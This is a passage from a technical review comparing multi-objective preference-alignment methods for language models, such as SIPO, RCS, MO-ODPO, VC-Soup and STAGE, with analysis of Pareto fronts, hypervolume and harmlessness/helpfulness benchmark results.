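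On the last combination, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, with nearly identical responses at every weighting. Training a separate reinforcement-learning model for each weighting spread the scores only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that these objectives barely conflict, so there is little trade-off between them.

"Barely conflict" is a confusing description of objectives that disagree on 56% of pairs. They are close to independent, and independence shouldn't reduce a front to a point. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution across the starting model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with correlation *ρ*. The best model under the usual drift penalty of strength β then raises the first objective by

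$$\frac{w+\rho\,(1-w)}{\beta}$$

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, this gain moves from *ρ*/β to 1/β, a range of (1 − *ρ*)/β. The range is zero only when the objectives agree perfectly. For the collapsed pair, the range is about 1.19/β, versus 1.65/β for harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF, so the front should be about 70% as wide.

Something besides the agreement rate must have narrowed this front further, because the other pair of summary objectives has almost the same rate and Lee and colleagues treat its front as less extreme. Training may barely have moved one of the scores, or the same change in style may have raised both, even though they were nearly unrelated at the start.

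### Fronts that collapse despite conflict

Other results in the same paper show that conflict isn't enough to make a model steerable. When Lee and colleagues kept the sampled weights concentrated around equal shares throughout training, the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Sampling more weights near the extremes restored it. The same concentration worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness.

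The front also collapsed when they reproduced MO-ODPO, which likewise writes the weights into the prompt but trains with DPO. For each pair of sampled responses, MO-ODPO labels the one with the higher weighted score as chosen. Conflicting pairs are common in BeaverTails, yet the front stayed collapsed. Further training improved the scores slightly without spreading them out.

A conflicting pair may teach the model little about the weights if the two responses differ much more on one objective than on the other. If one response is 0.6 points more harmless and 0.05 points less helpful, the label changes only when helpfulness has more than 92% of the weight, and few randomly drawn weights are that extreme. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the starting model, which may not have been steerable enough. The original MO-ODPO work used a larger model, trained all its parameters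 for longer and obtained a spread-out front.

The choice of measure can also decide which method appears best. On the first pair of summary objectives, four methods each came first on one of four measures:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Gap between best- and worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
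| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |

Hypervolume is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. Lower is better only in the gap column. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context also train one model for all weightings, while Bone Soups averages the parameters of several models. MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on hypervolume is well within the variation between runs.

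None of these columns isolates steerability. Hypervolume grows when a front moves outward as well as when it widens. The gap can mislead in either direction, because a model that ignores the weights has a gap of 0 if it always scores (2, 2) and a gap of 2 if it always scores (1, 3). The distance between a method's scores at the two extreme weightings would measure steerability more directly, and it would be 0 in both cases.

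## How the trained models compare on Pareto fronts

A method can respond strongly to the preference weights and still produce poor models at every weighting, so a comparison has to measure both the height and the width of a front. The true front is unknown outside synthetic problems like MOPO's, so researchers compare one method's front with another's, and the result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

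### What makes a comparison fair

Each method should produce models at the same set of weightings, because the ranking of the methods can change with the weighting. For example, at equal weights one method might score (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness and another (3.5, 3.5), which makes the first better on both. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, their scores might be (4.5, 3.5) and (6, 2), which gives the second method the higher weighted sum, 5.2 against 4.3.

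A fair comparison also requires giving each method the same amount of data and compute. A method that generates new responses often adds training pairs as well as changing existing ones, so a control run should add the same number of ordinary pairs. Compute at inference matters too, since MOD has to run several models at once and MODPO only one.

The judge that grades the models should not be the one that selected the training pairs. Otherwise a model can raise its score by learning that judge's mistakes.

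### Hypervolume

Hypervolume combines height and width in one number. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than every model on both objectives. Each model's scores then form the opposite corner of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. For two models with scores (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂) and a reference point (*r*₁, *r*₂), it is

$$(a_1-r_1)(b_1-r_2)+(a_2-r_1)(b_2-r_2)-\big(\min(a_1,a_2)-r_1\big)\big(\min(b_1,b_2)-r_2\big)$$

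The last term removes the overlap, which would otherwise count twice.

Suppose one method's two models score (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the reference point is (0, 0). The hypervolume is 8 + 8 − 4 = 12. A second method that scores (3.5, 3.5) at every weighting has a higher hypervolume, 12.25, even though changing the weighting does not let users trade one objective for the other.

Moving the reference point to (−2, −2) reverses the order, giving the first method a hypervolume of 32 and the second 30.25. With the original reference point, the first method also comes out ahead, 13 to 12.25, if it is tested at one more weighting, where it scores (3, 3). Comparing hypervolumes therefore means little unless the methods share a reference point and a set of weightings. The distance between a method's scores at the extreme weightings measures steerability more directly, and it is 2.8 for the first method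 and 0 for the second.

### SIPO at six weightings

Li and colleagues compared SIPO with MODPO, DPO soups, loss weighting and MOD at six weightings on each dataset. The models answered 500 test questions from BeaverTails and 188 from HelpSteer. Publicly released reward models, which SIPO's filter did not use, scored the answers. SIPO had the highest front on both datasets. MOD came second, and MODPO generally beat DPO soups and loss weighting.

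Only part of SIPO's lead over MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting comes from its new pairs. SIPO also uses MOD, both to generate its drafts and to combine the final models, and MOD already beat those three methods without any new pairs.

Comparing SIPO with MOD is more informative because both combine two single-objective models in the same way, but only SIPO's models have had a second round of training. SIPO's front was higher on both datasets. Li and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of SIPO's retrained models instead of combining them with MOD. This did much better than plain DPO soups on both datasets, so the second round helps with either method of combining the models.

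Neither comparison keeps the amount of training data equal. Each new response yields two pairs, so the second round adds 4,204 pairs to the 9,000 in BeaverTails and 738 to the 970 in HelpSteer. But extra training is unlikely to explain the gain, because retraining on the old conflicting pairs made results worse, as described earlier.

SIPO also beat all the baselines on BeaverTails when the starting model was Alpaca-7B, even without its rewriting stage. Li and colleagues left that stage out because Alpaca-7B can't process the long prompts it requires.

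SIPO's gain over MOD was larger on BeaverTails than on HelpSteer. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because BeaverTails has a larger share of conflicting pairs. It does in the full datasets, but probably not in this experiment's training sets, where about 54% of BeaverTails pairs and 60% of HelpSteer pairs conflict. A better explanation may be that BeaverTails supplied nearly six times as many new pairs. The two datasets' reward scales also differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

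### How much SIPO gained, and on which objective

According to the paper's introduction, SIPO's average gains on BeaverTails are 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness. The introduction doesn't name the baseline, but it is probably MOD, since a chart in the appendix shows the average improvement over MOD across the weightings. According to the results section, however, most of the BeaverTails improvement is in helpfulness.

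Both statements can be true. Suppose the baseline front is a straight line on which each extra point of helpfulness lowers harmlessness by 2 points. If every model gains 2.1 points of helpfulness and 3.0 of harmlessness, the new line is 3.6 points higher in helpfulness at any fixed level of harmlessness, and 7.2 points higher in harmlessness at any fixed level of helpfulness. The same shift can therefore look like a gain on either objective, depending on which one is held fixed. The two reward models also use different scales, so 3.0 points of harmlessness may be a smaller improvement than 2.1 points of helpfulness.

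Li and colleagues plot the fronts but do not report coordinates or hypervolumes, so it is hard to tell whether SIPO also changed the fronts' width. It could plausibly have narrowed them, because the second round trains both models on the same preferences.

### RCS at equal weights

In sequential training, RCS was usually the best of the methods tested. Xu and colleagues also trained models for harmlessness and helpfulness simultaneously, with equal weights. They used 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF and 10,000 from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM scored the responses for RCS. As in the sequential experiments, Llama Guard and GPT-4o graded the trained models, and neither was used to build the data.

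The table also includes a run on SafeRLHF alone, a dataset with labels for both objectives. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Both datasets: harmless | Both datasets: helpful | SafeRLHF only: harmless | SafeRLHF only: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.73 | 50.00 | 46.73 | 50.00 |
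| DPO on original pairs | 56.15 | 71.05 | – | – |
| DPO soups | 60.38 | 67.32 | 73.26 | 41.49 |
| MOD | 67.30 | 68.32 | 72.88 | 42.11 |
| MODPO | 69.42 | 75.03 | 57.50 | 51.80 |
| GRPO | 90.19 | 74.03 | – | – |
| RSDPO-W | 94.03 | 70.06 | 94.50 | 57.80 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00 | 69.06 | 96.73 | 58.87 |
| RCS | **96.34** | **77.01** | **98.07** | **62.36** |

RCS beat every other method on both measures in both runs, though some of the margins are small. Its lead over MO-ODPO in harmlessness on the combined data was 7 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and its lead over MODPO in helpfulness could be chance. But MO-ODPO was 8 points less helpful than RCS, and MODPO was 27 points less harmless.

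The comparison with RSDPO-W is the most informative about the dominance rule, since both methods sample responses and rank pairs by the same average reward. The rule raised the harmless rate by 2.3 points and the helpfulness win rate by 7. In the sequential ablation, by contrast, adding the rule lowered helpfulness by nearly 7 points, but the version without the rule ranked pairs by helpfulness alone. RSDPO-W ranks them by the average, so the chosen response can be less helpful than the rejected one if its harmlessness reward is much higher. The dominance rule excludes such pairs.

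The MODPO result is harder to interpret because the paper gives conflicting settings for it. One appendix lists equal weights, and another lists a weight of 0.9 for the current objective. If that objective was helpfulness, MODPO was trained for a different trade-off from the other methods, which would fit its high helpfulness and low harmlessness. The paper also gives no training settings for GRPO, so it is unclear how much compute its training used.

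### The 23.07% headline

According to the abstract, RCS improves harmlessness and helpfulness by an average of 23.07% over the original data. This figure is the percentage-point difference between two averages, 86.67 for RCS and 63.60 for DPO on the original pairs. The relative improvement is 36%.

The average also combines a 40.19-point rise in the harmless rate with a 5.96-point rise in the helpfulness win rate. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the dominance rule, since RSDPO-W's average is already 18.4 points above that of the original pairs, and RCS adds another 4.6.

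### Other models, harder prompts and more objectives

With Mistral as the starting model, RCS scored 95.76% on harmlessness and 78.88% on helpfulness. MO-ODPO scored 0.39 points higher on harmlessness, a difference of two answers, but nearly 9 points lower on helpfulness.

AdvBench leaves little room to separate methods that already score about 95%. Xu and colleagues therefore also used WildJailbreak, which contains prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. RCS again had the highest harmless rate at 66.50%, compared with 59.85% for MO-ODPO and 53.50% for RSDPO-W. About a third of RCS's answers were still harmful.

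Xu and colleagues then added truthfulness as a third objective and conciseness as a fourth. The table gives the harmless rate, helpfulness win rate and TruthfulQA score, in that order. The last column gives the average answer length in the four-objective experiment; shorter is better.

| Method | Three objectives | Four objectives | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.73, 50.00, 53.36 | 46.73, 50.00, 53.36 | 1,200 |
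| DPO on original pairs | 53.07, 70.06, 57.03 | 49.88, 64.34, 57.10 | 1,371 |
| DPO soups | 56.15, 60.00, 64.59 | – | – |
| MODPO | 48.84, 60.37, 55.78 | – | – |
| MO-ODPO | 91.73, 68.19, 67.45 | – | – |
| RSDPO-W | 87.88, 71.05, 66.19 | 96.15, 60.12, 68.02 | 1,268 |
| RCS | **92.30, 74.90, 68.89** | **99.23, 64.84, 71.85** | 1,234 |

RCS led on every measure with three objectives. With four, it again had the best scores, and its answers were shorter than those of the other trained models. But they were still longer than the original model's, so no method improved conciseness by this measure. RCS's helpfulness score was also about 10 points lower with four objectives than with three.

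### What one point can't show

All these comparisons use one model per method. For example, RCS's equal-weight model dominates MODPO's, but a MODPO model at another weighting could still be more helpful than any model RCS can produce.

Xu and colleagues tested RCS itself at three weightings:

| Weight on harmlessness | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97.50 | 71.05 |
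| 0.5 | 96.34 | 77.01 |
| 0.2 | 93.84 | 78.75 |

None of the three models dominates another, so RCS is steerable to some extent even though all its training pairs agree. The earlier result that agreeing pairs give the same model at every weighting applies to a fixed dataset, but RCS builds a new dataset for each weighting by picking the agreeing pair with the widest weighted gap. The developer can reuse the samples and their scores but has to train again for each new weighting.

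The three models span a modest range of 3.7 points in harmlessness and 7.7 in helpfulness. With the original model as the reference point, they have a hypervolume of 1,446, compared with 1,340 for the equal-weight model alone. RSDPO-W's single model has a hypervolume of 949. It is fairer to compare this with the equal-weight model's 1,340, because RSDPO-W might also gain from two more weightings.

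A single point is especially unsuitable for judging MO-ODPO, which trains one model to follow whatever weights the prompt states. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that MO-ODPO's reward scores vary widely under the same weights and overlap substantially under different ones. A visible gap between average scores can therefore overstate how much control a user has. For example, if a higher helpfulness weight raised the average helpfulness score by one standard deviation, and scores followed a normal distribution, a response written under the higher weight would be more helpful than one written under the lower weight only 76% of the time.

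Xie and colleagues try to reduce the overlap by adding a term to the loss. After the model generates a response under one set of weights, the term lowers the probability of that response under another, randomly drawn set. Unlike the rest of the loss, this term needs no preference labels, so it favors responses that vary with the weights even when the objectives agree.

### SIPO and RCS have no direct comparison

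None of these papers tests SIPO against RCS. Xu and colleagues cite SIPO as concurrent work but don't include it among their baselines.

The published results don't allow an indirect comparison either. Li and colleagues used Llama 2 and reported reward scores, while Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 and reported harmless rates and win rates. Both papers include MODPO, MOD and DPO soups, which might have provided a common reference, but the rankings differ. MOD beat MODPO in Li and colleagues' experiments, whereas MODPO beat MOD on both objectives in Xu and colleagues' main test.

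A direct test would give both methods the same starting model, prompts, reward models for selection, and number of candidate responses. It could also separate the effect of how each method writes responses from the effect of how it selects them, for instance by applying RCS's selection rule to SIPO's rewritten responses.

### Merging models trained on filtered data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed RCS, combine filtering with DPO soups in *VC-Soup*. They argue that conflicting pairs push single-objective models towards incompatible parameters, so averaging the parameters damages performance. Training each model on mostly agreeing pairs should keep the models compatible.

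VC-Soup starts with a separate preference dataset for each objective. Reward models score both responses in every pair on all *n* objectives, and each score difference is divided by the standard deviation of that objective's scores. If *g_j* is the resulting gap on objective *j*, the pair's value consistency is

$$\mathrm{VC}=\frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}}$$

Value consistency is the cosine of the angle between the vector of gaps and a vector of ones. It equals 1 if the chosen response wins by the same amount on every objective, and −1 if it loses by the same amount on every objective. The method keeps pairs whose value consistency is at least a threshold τ.

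With the earlier scores A (4, 2), B (2, 4) and C (3, 1), and a standard deviation of 1 on both objectives, three thresholds give:

| Pair | Gaps (helpfulness, harmlessness) | VC | Kept at τ = 0.71 | Kept at τ = 0 | Kept at τ = −0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1, 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| B over C | −1, 3 | 0.45 | no | yes | yes |
| A over B | 2, −2 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| C over B | 1, −3 | −0.45 | no | no | yes |

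The highest threshold, the cosine of 45 degrees, reproduces the dominance rule for two objectives. At a threshold of zero, the filter also keeps conflicting pairs whose gains at least equal their losses. The pair with B preferred over C passes, so B stays in the data as an example of a good response. Reversing a pair's label reverses the sign of its value consistency, so the same pair can't enter two datasets with opposite labels if the threshold is above zero.

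With more than two objectives, no single threshold matches the dominance rule, although *VC-Soup* describes these interpretations as extending naturally to that case. The threshold must be at least √((*n* − 1)/*n*) to exclude every conflicting pair and at most 1/√*n* to keep every dominating pair. Both limits are 0.71 for two objectives, but they are 0.82 and 0.58 for three, and 0.97 and 0.26 for fifteen. With three objectives, for example, gaps of (1, 0.1, 0.1) give a value consistency of 0.69 and gaps of (1, 1, −0.3) give 0.68, although the objectives agree on the first pair and conflict on the second.

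The measure also does not reflect how large the gaps are. A chosen response that is barely better on both objectives scores a perfect 1 if the two gaps are equal.

After filtering, the developer trains one DPO model per objective and averages their parameters using many weightings, which requires no further training. The developer then scores each merged model on a small validation set and discards any that another dominates.

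Filtered data can produce a range of trade-offs here because each objective has its own dataset, so the helpfulness and harmlessness models learn from different agreeing pairs. If both datasets contained the same pairs and the threshold were the strictest, the front would shrink to a point, as described earlier for DPO soups.

Xu, Wu and colleagues report that VC-Soup consistently outperforms existing methods. The most useful baseline for judging the filter is DPO soups with the same number of merged models and the same final selection, because picking the best of many merged models can improve the Pareto front even when the training data hasn't changed.

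### STAGE's comparison with 15 objectives

*STAGE* compares methods on a much larger set of 15 objectives. Its own method uses reinforcement learning on reward scores and controls when each objective enters training. It first ranks the objectives by difficulty in a short trial run, where an objective counts as hard if its score rises little or fluctuates a lot. Training starts with the hardest objective and adds the others one at a time without dropping any. A new objective enters once the score of every current objective stays close to its best level in that stage, or after 100 steps at the latest.

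Within each stage, the reward is a weighted sum in which lower-scoring objectives count more. Objective *i*, with a score *r_i* between 0 and 1, has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{1-r_i}}{\sum_j e^{1-r_j}}$$

If a response scores 0.9 on one objective and 0.3 on another, the objectives' weights are 35% and 65%, respectively. These weights depend on the response, not on a user's preferences, so the method produces one model rather than a Pareto front.

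The team tested each method on 16 benchmark measures, including truthfulness, general helpfulness and spam recognition. The table shows the average over all 16 and a second average, calculated from the published scores, that leaves out two measures from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: all 16 | Qwen3-0.6B: other 14 | Llama 3 8B: all 16 | Llama 3 8B: other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
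| Starting model | 32.78 | 34.40 | 52.38 | 55.25 |
| "RCS-adapted" | 38.58 | 39.56 | 57.01 | 58.89 |
| "Reward Soups" | 39.18 | **40.87** | 56.71 | 59.34 |
| Reinforcement learning, one overall score | 39.32 | 40.67 | 57.59 | 59.44 |
| STAGE | **44.81** | 40.29 | **62.93** | **60.57** |

STAGE leads by more than 5 points on both models, but nearly all of that lead comes from OR-Bench. On the other 14 measures, it falls slightly behind two baselines on Qwen and leads by about 1 point on Llama. Each method was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

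The "RCS-adapted" row uses the unfiltered pairs described earlier, which always prefer a large model's response to a small model's. It therefore measures how much a model gains from learning to prefer a much stronger model's writing, not the effect of the dominance rule. That gain alone can be large. When Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama with RCS, using a larger Llama's responses instead of its own raised the harmless rate from 80.76% to 90.38% and helpfulness from 61.98% to 65.09%.

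The "Reward Soups" label is also misleading. The team trained one model on the equally weighted sum of the 15 scores, whereas Rame and colleagues averaged the parameters of separate models.

The choice of judge seems to matter little here. Qwen3-235B supplied the training scores and GPT-5 graded the main results. When Qwen3-235B graded the Qwen3-0.6B models instead, STAGE still came first, with 45.23 against 38.99 for the RCS adaptation.
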